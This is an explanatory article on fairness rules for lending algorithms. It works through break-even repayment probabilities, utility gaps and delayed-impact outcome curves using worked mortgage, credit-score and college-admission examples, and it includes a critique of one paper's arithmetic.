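# When Equal Loan Acceptance Rates Hurt a Protected Group, and How Cut-offs Can Be Adjusted

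## How a lender's cut-off works, and how a borrower can lose by being accepted

Equal acceptance rates is a fairness rule that requires a lender to accept the same share of applicants from two groups, such as black and white applicants. Computer scientists usually call it demographic parity; *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also lists the names statistical parity, group fairness and benchmarking. The rule is meant to help the group that lenders turn away more often, but a borrower who defaults can end up worse off than an applicant who was refused. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) showed in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that the rule can therefore lower the average credit score of the group it is meant to help. Whether this happens depends on how likely repayment must be for a loan to benefit the lender, and how likely it must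 be for the loan to benefit the borrower.

### From a score to a cut-off

A credit score is a number that ranks people by how likely they are to repay. The US Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes how model builders make one. They take a sample of past accounts, some repaid and some not, and find the facts in the credit records that best predicted the result. A typical model uses eight to fifteen of these facts and assigns points to each, and an applicant's score is the sum of the points. The FICO score, the most widely used in the United States, runs from 300 to 850 and ranks people by the chance that they will fall seriously behind on any of their accounts in the next 18 to 24 months. About 40% of new accounts opened by people scoring below 520 later had serious problems, such as a payment at least 90 days late, compared with under 1% for people scoring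 760 or above. Some people with excellent scores still default, and some with terrible scores repay.

Federal Reserve staff also matched 301,536 credit records to demographic data. Within every group they examined, people with higher scores defaulted less often. Average scores differed substantially between groups, and were lower for black and Hispanic people than for non-Hispanic white and Asian people. Black borrowers also fell seriously behind more often, on average, than other borrowers with similar scores, so the same score can correspond to different repayment probabilities in different groups. The calculations below avoid this problem by ranking applicants on the repayment probability itself, which a real lender can only estimate.

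A cut-off is the lowest score, or the lowest repayment probability, at which a lender accepts an applicant. Each lender sets its own according to how much risk it will bear. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give a FICO score of 620 as a common cut-off for prime-rate loans in the United States. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from US lenders, used the same minimum score in its automated underwriting system until November 2025. For new loan files, it has replaced that score with a minimum standard based on the system's own assessment of risk (*Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes*, 2025).

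The cut-off determines the acceptance rate, which is the share of a group's applicants who score at or above the cut-off and get a loan. The acceptance rate also determines the cut-off. A lender that wants to accept 30% of a group starts with the highest-scoring applicant and works down until it has accepted 30%, drawing lots if several people at the cut-off have the same score. Liu and colleagues prove that each such cut-off rule corresponds to exactly one acceptance rate, and vice versa. They also prove that, for any given acceptance rate, accepting applicants from the top down is best for both the lender's profit and the group's average outcome, provided that the profit on a loan and the benefit to the borrower both rise with the score. It is therefore enough to study cut-offs, without considering more elaborate ways of choosing applicants.

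Two groups whose applicants have different scores will usually have different acceptance rates under one cut-off. To equalise the rates, the lender needs a different cut-off for each group.

### Two rules that count acceptances

In symbols, equal acceptance rates means

P(accepted | protected group) = P(accepted | comparison group),

where the protected group is the one that the rule should help and the comparison group is the other. Hardt and colleagues object to this on two grounds. A lender can satisfy the rule by choosing well-qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, so long as the percentages match, and this can happen quite innocently when the lender has little data on the second group. The rule also forbids a perfect prediction. Suppose that 90% of one group and 70% of the other would repay. A lender that somehow knew exactly who these people were could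 not simply accept them all and refuse everyone else.

They propose equal opportunity in its place, which applies only to people who would repay:

P(accepted | would repay, protected group) = P(accepted | would repay, comparison group).

The perfectly informed lender passes this test because it accepts everyone who would repay in both groups. An ordinary lender does not know who will repay and must use probabilities, so ten applicants who each repay with probability 0.9 count as nine repayers.

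Neither formula has a term for how the loan affects the borrower. This would hardly matter if every loan helped its borrower, because more acceptances would then always mean more benefit.

### Three outcomes and two break-evens

Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the borrower, measured in money, credit-score points or any other stated unit. The utility is R for an applicant who gets a loan and repays it, D for one who gets a loan and defaults, and N for one whom the lender rejects. Rejection has only one value because nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The three numbers are benchmarks for the whole population, and Fadina and Schmidt note that individuals may experience the same outcome differently.

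Group utility is the average over all of a group's applicants, including the rejected ones. If *a* is the acceptance rate and *s* is the share of all applicants who both get a loan and repay it, then

group utility = N + *a*(D − N) + *s*(R − D).

From left to right, this starts with everyone rejected, at N each. Each acceptance moves someone from N to D, and each repayment then lifts someone from D to R.

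For a single applicant who repays with probability *p*, a loan is worth *p*R + (1 − *p*)D on average, and a rejection is worth N. The loan is the better of the two when *p*R + (1 − *p*)D > N. Rearranged, that is *p*(R − D) > N − D, which gives

borrower's break-even = (N − D)/(R − D).

Applicants whose probability of repaying is above this break-even point gain on average by being accepted, and those below it lose. This assumes that repaying is better for the applicant than rejection, and that rejection is better than default. If default were no worse than rejection (D at least as high as N), the break-even point would be zero or less and no loan could hurt anyone on average.

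Liu and colleagues measure utility in credit-score points. In their simulation, a repaid loan adds 75 points, a default subtracts 150, and a rejection changes nothing. (A real rejection can lower a score slightly, but they judge the effect small compared with a default's.) With R = 75, D = −150 and N = 0, the borrower breaks even at a repayment probability of 150/225, or 2/3. These values are assumed rather than measured, and a credit score leaves out what the borrower did with the money. A loan that paid for a car to get to work might be worth having even with a much lower chance of repayment.

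The lender's side works the same way. If it earns *g* on a repaid loan and loses *l* on a default, its average profit on an applicant is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*, and this is zero at

lender's break-even = *l*/(*g* + *l*).

A lender that earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default breaks even when the chance of repayment is 4/5, or 0.8. Hardt and colleagues use a similar figure, 82%, because that is the share of people with a FICO score of 620 who do not default on any of their accounts. The chance of default on a particular new loan at that score is only about 2%, so 0.8 is better treated as a convenient number for examples than as a description of American banks' cut-offs.

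Both break-evens equal loss/(loss + gain), so they depend only on the ratio of loss to gain. In the example, the borrower could lose twice as much as they could gain, and the lender four times as much, so the lender needs a higher chance of repayment. Liu and colleagues assume that lenders generally have the higher break-even, because a bank loses the sum it lent if the borrower defaults and earns only the interest if the borrower repays. Under this assumption, a lender free to choose its own cut-off accepts only people who can expect to gain from the loan.

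That assumption will not hold everywhere. Fadina and Schmidt point out that a mortgage bank can sell the house after a default, which leaves the bank with a fairly small risk and the borrower with a substantial one. If the bank's break-even then falls below the borrower's, the bank can make loans that hurt borrowers simply by seeking profit, even without a fairness rule. Many lenders also charge riskier borrowers a higher interest rate, which raises *g* and reduces R, so the lender's break-even goes down and the borrower's goes up.

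### The average borrower and the marginal borrower

A marginal borrower is an applicant just above or below the cut-off, who would get a different decision if the lender moved it slightly. Figures on how borrowers fare are usually averages over everyone with a loan, and the average borrower can be in a very different position from a marginal one.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), an audit of about 80,000 personal loans from a US online platform, explains why a single cut-off can produce different default rates in different groups. Suppose a lender estimates risk perfectly and accepts everyone whose chance of default is under 10%. Default rates can still differ between groups, because each group's rate is an average over all its accepted members, and most of one group may be near 2% while most of the other are near 8%. In an illustration in *A Simple, Statistically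 Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), a single cut-off of 50% leads to repayment rates of 71% among one group's borrowers and 64% among the other's. An investigator who looked only at those averages would wrongly conclude that the first group had faced a stricter standard. This problem is called infra-marginality, a term used in the title of *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016).

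The riskiest people a lender accepts are those at the cut-off, so these marginal borrowers should default more often than the average borrower. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimates that they did in US consumer credit, with a default rate for marginal borrowers of 6.9% among minority borrowers and 6.3% among the rest.

Those studies test for discrimination, but the same arithmetic applies to borrowers' gains. Suppose a lender accepts four people, three of whom repay with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.5. In the credit-score units above, the first three gain 52.5 points each on average (0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 150), while the fourth loses 37.5. The average over all four is a gain of 30 points, but that doesn't help decide whether the fourth person should have received the loan.

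As a lender lowers its cut-off for a group, group utility rises as long as the next person accepted is above the borrower's break-even point, and falls after that. It stays positive until the losses from later loans exceed the gains from earlier ones. Until then, the group as a whole is still better off than it would be without loans, even though each additional loan makes it worse off.

### Three comparisons

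"Worse off" needs a second term, and three different ones are in use.

The utility gap is the comparison group's utility minus the protected group's when both face the same lending rule. Fadina and Schmidt treat a positive gap as a disadvantage for the protected group. Liu and colleagues instead compare how one group fares under different rules. A fairness rule does relative harm if it leaves the group with less than it would have had under the lender's unconstrained choice, which is the most profitable choice when no fairness rule applies. It does active harm if it leaves the group with less than if none of its members had received a loan.

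A fairness rule can narrow the gap between two groups while making the protected group worse off. Suppose rejection is worth 0, and a rule lowers the protected group's utility from 10 to 8 and the comparison group's from 20 to 12. The gap shrinks from 10 to 4, but the protected group suffers relative harm because it is worse off than it was without the rule. It does not suffer active harm, because it is still better off than it would be with no loans at all. Active harm is more serious. When the lender is more cautious than the borrower, active harm also implies relative harm, because an unconstrained lender would have left the group no worse off than with no loans.

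### The two-group example

We can try different rules on the same people by inventing a small population. Group A is the protected group and group B is the comparison group. The utilities are still 75 points for repaying, −150 for a default and 0 for a rejection, and the lender still earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default.

| Repayment probability | People per 100 in A | People per 100 in B | Borrower's average change in score | Lender's average profit |
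|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 80 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 0 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | −37.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 0 | −82.5 | −2.5 |

The 20 people in group A who repay with probability 0.7 are above the borrower's break-even point of 2/3 but below the lender's of 0.8. They would gain a little from a loan, and the lender would lose a little by making it.

An unconstrained lender sets a cut-off of 0.8 for everyone, so it lends only to people in the top row. It accepts 40% of group A and 80% of group B. It also fails equal opportunity, because it accepts 36 of the 66 people in A who would repay (55%) and 72 of the 82 in B (88%). Group utility is 21 points in A and 42 in B, a utility gap of 21.

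## A mortgage calculation: equal acceptance at 80%, and which way to move the rate

In the two-group example, the lender accepts 40% of group A and 80% of group B, so we would expect a gap in group utility. A gap can also remain when the acceptance rates are equal. Fadina and Schmidt illustrate this with an invented mortgage bank that accepts 80% of both groups. Because of an arithmetic error, they conclude that the bank should cut the protected group's rate to 60%. With their own figures, that cut would at least triple the gap. If new borrowers repay as reliably as existing ones, the bank closes the gap by accepting about 86% of the protected group.

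### Where a utility gap comes from

In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) object that fairness rules based only on predictions, such as equal acceptance rates and equal opportunity, ignore the consequences of those predictions. Fadina and Schmidt's utility gap takes these consequences into account.

Their full framework has four outcomes, because rejection may cost more to an applicant who would have repaid than to one who would have defaulted. The version for loans merges the two kinds of rejection and keeps the utilities R (repay), D (default) and N (rejected). Subtracting the protected group's utility from the comparison group's gives

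utility gap = (R − D) × (difference in the share accepted and repaying) + (D − N) × (difference in acceptance rates),

where each difference is the comparison group's figure minus the protected group's.

Equal acceptance rates make the second term zero and leave the first alone. If both groups have the acceptance rate *a*, the formula shrinks to

utility gap = *a* × (R − D) × (difference in repayment rates among accepted applicants).

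Equal acceptance removes the gap if accepted borrowers in both groups repay equally often. Fadina and Schmidt prove a version of this. If the protected group's borrowers repay less often, a gap remains at any common acceptance rate above zero.

Equal opportunity requires equal acceptance rates across groups among people who would repay. Equalized odds is stricter because it also requires equal rates among people who would default. Fadina and Schmidt note that a lender can satisfy both equalized odds and equal acceptance and still leave a gap between the groups. Suppose a bank accepts 80% of applicants by lottery. Future repayers and future defaulters have the same chance of acceptance in both groups, so the bank passes both tests. But if 95% of one group and 90% of the other would repay, the second group still ends up with more defaults and lower utility.

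In practice, a regulator or lender would allow a small difference between groups. Under ε-fairness, a system passes if the groups' probabilities differ by no more than a tolerance ε (epsilon), say five percentage points. Fadina and Schmidt first circulated their paper in May 2024 as *The Unfairness of ε-Fairness*. Its main theorem is that passing such a test guarantees nothing about utility. If the probabilities differ at all, then for any number K there are utilities that produce a utility gap of at least K between the groups.

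The proof sets every utility except R to zero and makes R equal to the desired gap divided by the difference between the groups in the share who are accepted and repay. If that difference is four percentage points, a gap of 1 million requires R to be 25 million. The theorem is correct, but it allows stakes of any size, and multiplying all utilities by a thousand also multiplies the gap by a thousand. A second result is more useful in practice. If none of the three differences between utilities in the full formula exceeds K, and none of the three differences in probability exceeds ε, the gap is at most 3εK. Groups that are close on all the relevant probabilities are therefore close in utility, relative to the stakes. Limiting only the difference in acceptance rates doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't limit the difference in repayment.

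### The mortgage example

The example concerns a house costing 300,000 (Fadina and Schmidt name no currency). The buyer has 90,000 in savings and borrows the other 210,000 for ten years. The three utilities come from these sums:

- **Repay: 310,000.** The house rises in value to 400,000, and the calculation subtracts the buyer's 90,000.
- **Default: 160,000.** The house sells for 300,000 in a good case and 200,000 in a bad one. The average is 250,000, less the same 90,000.
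- **Rejected: 190,000.** The applicant keeps the 90,000, earns 200,000 over the ten years and pays 100,000 in rent.

A default therefore leaves the borrower 30,000 worse off than a rejection, and repaying is worth 150,000 more than defaulting. The borrower breaks even at a 30,000/150,000, or 20%, chance of repaying. This is far below the two-thirds in the credit-score example because a successful mortgage is worth so much to the borrower.

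These utilities depend heavily on what is counted. The sums deduct the 90,000 from the buyer's result but include it in the rejected applicant's. If all three utilities measured the change in wealth since the start, rejection would be worth 100,000, which is less than default, so no mortgage in the example could hurt its borrower. But the sums also leave out mortgage interest and the distress of losing a home, both of which would make borrowing look worse. The published values are still adequate for testing the argument, and the calculations below use them unchanged.

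The bank accepts 80% of each group. Among those it accepts, 95% of the comparison group and 90% of the protected group repay. Per 100 applicants, that means 76 people in the comparison group who get a mortgage and repay it, and 72 in the protected group. The gap is

150,000 × (0.76 − 0.72) − 30,000 × (0.80 − 0.80) = 6,000.

In full, group utility is 280,000 in the comparison group and 274,000 in the protected group.

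The 6,000 is the difference between the two groups' outcomes and does not show whether lending has harmed anyone. Without mortgages, both groups would stand at 190,000, so the protected group gains 84,000 per applicant from the bank's lending and suffers no active harm. We cannot tell whether it suffers relative harm, because the example does not include the rates the bank would choose without a fairness rule. If the bank would otherwise have accepted only 70% of the protected group, the equal rate of 80% would have helped that group, as long as the extra borrowers had on average more than a 20% chance of repaying.

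### Why a 60% rate cannot close the gap

Fadina and Schmidt take the default probabilities as fixed and look for an acceptance rate *p* for the protected group that brings the gap to zero. Their printed equation is

−30,000 × (0.8 − *p*) = −60,000,

and their answer is *p* = 0.6. The equation has one zero too many. As printed, its solution is −1.2, which cannot be an acceptance rate. With −6,000 on the right, matching the gap they have just calculated, the solution is indeed 0.6.

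The misprint does not affect the answer, but a second error does. The equation changes the protected group's acceptance rate but keeps the share who are accepted and repay at 72%. If the bank accepts only 60 people out of 100, the equation still has 72 of them repaying, which is an impossible repayment rate of 120%.

The table shows what could happen instead. Each group's utility is 190,000, minus 30,000 times the acceptance rate, plus 150,000 times the share who are accepted and repay.

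| Protected group | Accepted, per 100 | Accepted and repaying, per 100 | Group utility | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 72 | 274,000 | 6,000 |
| Published solution | 60 | 72 (impossible) | 280,000 | 0 |
| Rate cut to 60%, and 90% of borrowers repay | 60 | 54 | 253,000 | 27,000 |
| Rate cut to 60%, and every borrower repays | 60 | 60 | 262,000 | 18,000 |
| Bank rejects exactly the 8 future defaulters | 72 | 72 | 276,400 | 3,600 |
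| Rate raised to 85.7%, and 90% of borrowers repay | 85.7 | 77.1 | 280,000 | 0 |

If the bank cuts the rate to 60% and its borrowers are as reliable as before, the gap grows from 6,000 to 27,000. The protected group loses 21,000 per applicant, because 18 of the 20 people newly turned away would have repaid. Choosing borrowers better would reduce the gap, but only to 18,000 even if all 60 repaid, so the published answer fails whichever 60 people the bank chooses.

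The published solution implicitly assumes that all 20 rejected people would have defaulted. Turning away someone who is certain to default raises that person's utility by 30,000, so doing this for 20 people in every 100 raises the group average by 6,000, which is exactly the gap. But only 8 of the 80 borrowers default. Rejecting all 8 raises the average by 2,400 and leaves 3,600 of the gap.

A bank that knew in advance who would repay could go further and replace the 8 defaulters with applicants it had wrongly rejected. Each borrower who repays is 120,000 better off than if rejected, and the comparison group's utility is 90,000 above the level with no loans. To close the gap, even this bank would therefore have to accept at least 75 of every 100 people in the protected group, all of them repayers.

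A later version of the paper, which cites work from 2026, still has both the −60,000 and the 60% rate.

### The rate that closes the gap

Suppose that the share of borrowers who repay stays the same as the acceptance rate changes. Each group then has a fixed average gain from acceptance, which is the average utility of its borrowers minus the utility of rejection. If *r* is the group's repayment rate,

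average gain = *r*R + (1 − *r*)D − N.

In the comparison group, this is 0.95 × 310,000 + 0.05 × 160,000 − 190,000, or 112,500. In the protected group it is 105,000. A group's utility is N plus its acceptance rate times its average gain. Setting the two groups' utilities equal, and cancelling N, gives

protected group's rate = comparison group's rate × (comparison group's average gain ÷ protected group's average gain).

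With the mortgage figures, the protected group's acceptance rate would need to be 0.80 × 112,500/105,000, or about 85.7%. The group gains slightly less from each mortgage, so it needs slightly more of them to reach the same total.

The formula gives the protected group the higher rate as long as both average gains are positive, which here means that more than 20% of each group's borrowers repay. The repayment rates in this example, 90% and 95%, are far above that threshold. If the protected group's average gain were negative and the comparison group's positive, the formula would return a negative rate. If the bank could change only the protected group's rate, the best it could do for that group would be to stop lending to it, and a gap would remain. If both groups lost on average and the protected group lost more per loan, the formula would give the protected group the lower rate. When repayment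 quality is constant and worse in the protected group, lowering that group's rate equalises utility only in this last case.

The same formula can also be used to change the comparison group's rate. Cutting that rate to about 74.7% and leaving the protected group's at 80% closes the gap by taking 6,000 per applicant from the comparison group, without benefiting anyone in the protected group.

Real repayment rates can differ by more than the five points in the example. In *Measuring Fairness in the US Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2024) linked applications to payment records for about 39 million American mortgages taken out between 2004 and 2021. Within two years, 8.3% of black borrowers and 2.3% of white borrowers had fallen more than 90 days behind. With the same utilities and a common acceptance rate of 80%, the formula would give a gap of 7,200 and an equalising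 rate of 86.7%. These results only give a sense of scale, because falling 90 days behind is not the same as losing the house, and borrowers have more time to get into trouble over ten years than over two. The calculation also assumes equal acceptance rates, but the lenders refused black applicants more often than white applicants.

The difference in default rates ranged from 3 to 12 percentage points over the period, and it widened during the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the COVID-19 pandemic. At 80% acceptance, each percentage point adds 1,200 to the gap in the mortgage example, so the gap would range from 3,600 to 14,400. If a bank set the protected group's acceptance rate in a calm year and kept it fixed, that rate would be wrong when the difference widened.

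### When the extra borrowers are riskier

Constant repayment quality is a convenient assumption. If the bank ranks applicants well, the next people it accepts will probably repay less often than the existing 90%, and the repayment chance of these marginal borrowers is what matters.

An extra borrower with a repayment chance of *m* gains 150,000*m* − 30,000 on average. To raise the group average by 6,000, the extra borrowers among every 100 applicants need to gain 600,000 in total.

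| Average repayment chance of the extra borrowers | Extra acceptances needed, per 100 applicants | Resulting acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.7 | 85.7% |
| 70% | 8.0 | 88.0% |
| 50% | 13.3 | 93.3% |
| 40% | 20.0 | 100% |
| 30% | 40.0 | Impossible: accepting everyone leaves a gap of 3,000 |
| 20% or less | No number is enough | Raising the rate does not narrow the gap |

So 85.7% is best read as the lowest rate that would work if the bank ranks applicants correctly. If the next applicants are less likely to repay, the right rate could be anywhere up to 100%, or no rate may work. But raising the rate is still the right direction as long as those applicants have a better than 20% chance of repaying.

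Elzayn and colleagues tried to find marginal applicants in the American data. They looked for pairs of nearly identical applications that probably came from one person, and kept the pairs in which one lender had approved the applicant and another had refused. Marginal black and Hispanic applicants defaulted more often than marginal white ones. Given these results, a bank could not assume that raising the protected group's acceptance rate would bring in borrowers as likely to repay as the comparison group's marginal borrowers. But the comparison between groups does not settle which way to move the rate, because that depends on whether the protected group's own marginal borrowers are above or below the borrower's break-even.

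### When lowering the rate does help

Lowering the acceptance rate raises the protected group's utility if the people no longer accepted have, on average, less than a 20% chance of repaying. This can happen even in a group with a high average repayment rate. Suppose that 76 of the 80 accepted people each repay with probability 0.94 and the other 4 each repay with probability 0.14, so the average is still 90%. Each of those 4 has an expected loss of 9,000 compared with being rejected. Refusing them therefore helps the group, but only by 360 per applicant, averaged over all 100 applicants, and the gap falls from 6,000 to 5,640.

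A mortgage bank might well accept such people. In the paper's bad case, the house sells for 200,000 against a mortgage of 210,000, so the bank loses at most 10,000 of what it lent, and in the good case it loses none. Fadina and Schmidt wrongly treat a lower acceptance rate as if it removed only such borrowers.

Defaulters are hard to identify in advance. Elzayn and colleagues studied people who had applied for several mortgages and eventually got one. Among the black borrowers in this group, those who later repaid had been refused at least once about as often as those who later defaulted. This sample is too selective to describe refusals in general, but the result makes it unlikely that a bank could cut its acceptance rate and lose only the borrowers who would default.

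Among borrowers who had applied several times and repaid, about half of white borrowers and more than two-thirds of black borrowers had been refused at least once. Those who had been refused could have benefited from an earlier acceptance. They are also the people a lower acceptance rate would be most likely to turn away by mistake, since they were close enough to the cut-off for lenders to disagree about them.

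### The college example, where even 100% is too low

Fadina and Schmidt's other main example is college admission, and there they reach the opposite recommendation by the correct route. A college admits 80% of both groups. Of those admitted, 90% of the comparison group and 70% of the protected group complete their studies. Completing is worth 170,000 and every other outcome is worth zero. The gap is

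170,000 × 0.80 × (0.90 − 0.70) = 27,200.

Dropping out does no harm in this version, so each admission either helps or has no effect, and the college should admit more of the protected group. The formula above gives an equalising rate of 0.80 × 0.90/0.70, or 102.9%. Even admitting everyone in the protected group leaves a gap of 3,400, because 70 out of 100 complete their studies, compared with 72 out of 100 in the comparison group.

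The result changes if the number of places is fixed, because each extra place for the protected group then comes from the comparison group. Fadina and Schmidt imagine 1,250 applicants for 1,000 places, with 250 applicants in the protected group. The two groups' utilities become equal when the college admits 97.3% of the protected group and about 75.7% of the comparison group. The protected group gains about 20,600 per applicant and the comparison group loses about 6,600, so some of the equality comes from making the comparison group worse off. The number of people who complete falls slightly, from 860 to about 851.

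In its college example, the 2024 version of the paper gave the remaining gap at full admission as about 500 and the equalising rate with fixed places as 95%. The later version corrects these figures to 3,400 and 97.3% but leaves the mortgage example unchanged.

The 170,000 figure is less certain than the arithmetic. Fadina and Schmidt take it from the economist Douglas Webber, as the difference between lifetime earnings of 1,590,000 with "some college" and 1,420,000 with only a high-school education. The working-paper version, *Are College Costs Worth it?* (Webber, 2015), uses "some college" for people who attended without getting a four-year degree. The expected earnings for people starting a degree already allow for the roughly 40% who do not graduate within six years. Neither figure would measure the value of completing a degree, which is probably higher. A higher value would widen the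 gap in money terms, but the equalising rate would stay at 102.9%, because the value of completing appears in both groups' average gains and cancels out.

In a variant with student loans, someone who drops out is left with a debt of 60,000. Admission can now do harm, which brings the example closer to lending. Completing is worth 230,000 more than dropping out, and the gap at equal admission rates rises to 36,800. An applicant breaks even at a 26% chance of completing, far below the protected group's 70%, so admitting more of that group still benefits it. Admitting everyone leaves a gap of 16,600. The debt figure is pessimistic, because Webber uses $60,000 for a student's debt at graduation in a high-cost case, near the 90th percentile of student debt, and someone who left early would often owe less.

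### Changing repayment and the cost of default

Fadina and Schmidt conclude that if admitting everyone is not enough, the college must reduce the protected group's failure rate, and this part of their argument is sound. With everyone admitted and no student debt, raising the protected group's completion rate from 70% to 72% would close the remaining gap. With the debt, it would have to reach about 77%. If the college kept both admission rates at 80%, the protected group's completion rate would have to reach 90%, with or without the debt.

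The mortgage example assumes that the bank can't control default probabilities, though Fadina and Schmidt call them an important part of fairness. At an 80% acceptance rate, each percentage-point rise in the protected group's repayment rate is worth 1,200 per applicant. A five-point rise closes the whole gap without changing anyone's chance of getting a mortgage. The example leaves open whether a bank could achieve that rise, for instance by offering payment holidays or smaller loans.

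Making default less costly also helps. Suppose borrowers who default end up with 190,000 instead of 160,000, because they get a better price for the house or more time to sell it. Default is then no worse than rejection, so no mortgage can hurt its borrower. Both groups gain, and the protected group gains twice as much because it has twice as many defaults. But the gap only falls from 6,000 to 4,800, because defaulters still miss out on the rise in the house's value. If this were the only measure and only the protected group received it, its defaulters would have to end up with 235,000 to close the gap.

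A single value for default also hides large differences between borrowers. Fadina and Schmidt sketch a fuller model in which each borrower's wealth at the end of the mortgage follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The borrower defaults if this wealth falls short of the mortgage, so that

probability of default = Φ((mortgage − average wealth)/standard deviation),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Small differences in wealth can produce large differences in default. With a mortgage of 200,000 and a standard deviation of 30,000, average wealth of about 249,000 gives a default rate of 5%, and about 238,000 gives 10%. A 4% difference in average wealth is thus enough to double the rate.

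After a default, the house is sold. If the proceeds and the borrower's remaining wealth cover the mortgage, the borrower keeps what is left. Otherwise, the model assumes the borrower loses the original savings. Fadina and Schmidt have German mortgages in mind, where the owner remains liable for the whole debt, so the real loss could be larger. The loss would be smaller in places where the lender can take the house but cannot pursue the borrower for the rest. The same repayment probability could then lie above the borrower's break-even in one country and below it in another, so a bank would need to move its cut-off in opposite directions in the two countries to help the same group.

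## An experiment with US credit scores: equal acceptance rates and falling scores

Fadina and Schmidt assign their mortgage bank an acceptance rate of 80% for both groups. A real lender required to accept both groups at the same rate would normally choose the most profitable one. Liu and colleagues worked out this rate and how it would change the protected group's credit scores. In their simulation with American data, the black group's average score fell when a default cost the lender four times the profit on a repaid loan, but not when it cost ten times the profit.

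### One round of lending

The model has two groups, each with its own spread of scores, and one lender. Everyone applies once. The lender accepts or rejects each applicant, each borrower repays or defaults, the scores change, and the model stops. Liu and colleagues justify a single round by arguing that the designer of a lending system usually knows when the next review is due, and that over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than who got a loan. Later simulations run for longer, including those in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) and *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026).

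With a gain of 75 points for repaying and a loss of 150 for defaulting, a borrower who repays with probability *p* can expect a change of 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*), or 225*p* − 150. For the whole group,

average change = sum over all scores of (share of the group with that score) × (chance of acceptance at that score) × (expected change at that score).

Rejected applicants add nothing to this sum because their scores stay the same. The lender's total profit is a similar sum, but it uses profit instead of score change and weights each group by its share of all applicants. A group's size therefore affects the lender's decisions, although it does not appear in the formula for the group's own average score change.

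### The curve of average score change

Liu and colleagues plot a group's average change in credit score against its acceptance rate and call the result the outcome curve. The curve starts at zero because nobody has a loan at an acceptance rate of 0%. Its slope at any other rate is the expected score change for the marginal borrower, the last person accepted at that rate. A lender that accepts the highest scorers first reaches people who are less and less likely to repay, so the slope can only fall as the acceptance rate rises. The curve climbs until the marginal borrower is at the borrower's break-even, where the expected score change is zero, and then turns down.

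In group A of the two-group example, the curve has four straight pieces:

| Acceptance rate in A | Last people accepted, per 100 | Expected change for each of them | Average change in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 who repay with probability 0.9 | +52.5 | +21.0 |
| 60% | 20 who repay with probability 0.7 | +7.5 | +22.5 |
| 80% | 20 who repay with probability 0.5 | −37.5 | +15.0 |
| 100% | 20 who repay with probability 0.3 | −82.5 | −1.5 |

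An unconstrained lender accepts 40% of group A. The curve peaks at 60%, the best rate for A, and by 64% it has fallen back to 21.0, its value at 40%. A rule that moves A's rate to anywhere between 40% and 64% therefore helps the group. A rate above 64% does relative harm, and a rate above about 98%, where the curve reaches zero, does active harm.

The averages combine large gains and losses. If the lender raises A's acceptance rate from 40% to 80%, it makes 40 more loans per 100 applicants. On average, 24 of the new borrowers repay and gain 75 points each, and 16 default and lose 150 each. The gains total 1,800 points and the losses 2,400, so the group average is 6 points lower.

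Some groups cannot suffer active harm at any acceptance rate. Group B's average change peaks at 42.0 points and is still 34.5 if the lender accepts everyone. If everyone in a group had less than a two-thirds chance of repaying, the average change would fall as soon as the lender accepted anyone, and the best acceptance rate would be zero.

### Why an unconstrained lender does no active harm

Liu and colleagues prove that an unconstrained lender does no active harm as long as the repayment probability it needs to break even is higher than the one at which a borrower's expected score starts to rise. Everyone it accepts can then expect a higher score, so the average expected change in scores cannot be negative.

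The stricter break-even also means that the lender stops accepting people at or before the peak of the curve. In group A, it rejects the 20 people who repay with probability 0.7, and a fairness rule could help by getting them accepted.

The guarantee no longer holds if the lender loses little on a default. Suppose that a default cost the lender only 0.4 times the profit on a repaid loan, perhaps because it could sell the borrower's house. Its break-even repayment probability would be about 0.29. It would accept everyone in A, and the group's average score would fall by 1.5 points even without a fairness rule.

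### How the lender chooses the common rate

Under equal acceptance rates, the lender has to raise or lower both groups' rates together. It gains from raising the common rate as long as

(A's share of applicants × profit on A's marginal borrower) + (B's share × profit on B's marginal borrower) > 0.

Between acceptance rates of 40% and 60%, the marginal borrower in group A costs the lender 0.5 and the one in group B earns it 0.5, so raising the shared rate increases profit if A makes up less than half of all applicants. Between 60% and 80%, the marginal borrower in A costs 1.5 and the one in B still earns 0.5, so raising the rate increases profit only if A makes up less than a quarter of applicants. Above 80%, the lender loses money on marginal borrowers in both groups.

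| A's share of applicants | Acceptance rate | Average change in A | Average change in B | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any share, with no fairness rule | 40% in A, 80% in B | +21.0 | +42.0 | 21.0 |
| Under a quarter | 80% in both | +15.0 | +42.0 | 27.0 |
| A quarter to a half | 60% in both | +22.5 | +31.5 | 9.0 |
| Over a half | 40% in both | +21.0 | +21.0 | 0 |

The likelihood of repayment in A is the same in every row, but the effect of equal acceptance depends on A's share of applicants. When A is a small minority, equal acceptance hurts A and widens the utility gap from 21 points to 27. When A is between a quarter and a half of applicants, it helps A and narrows the gap. When A is the majority, the gap closes completely, but only because B loses half its gain, while A gets nothing.

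A small group gets the high rate because there are few people in it to lose money on. If 180 of 1,000 applicants are in A, the lender can equalise the rates by raising A's to 80%. This adds 36 people who repay with probability 0.7 and 36 who repay with probability 0.5, at a total cost of 72 (counting the profit on one repaid loan as 1). Lowering B's rate to 40% instead would mean giving up 328 good borrowers and a profit of 164. Setting both rates at 60% would cost 100, so raising A's rate to 80% is the cheapest option.

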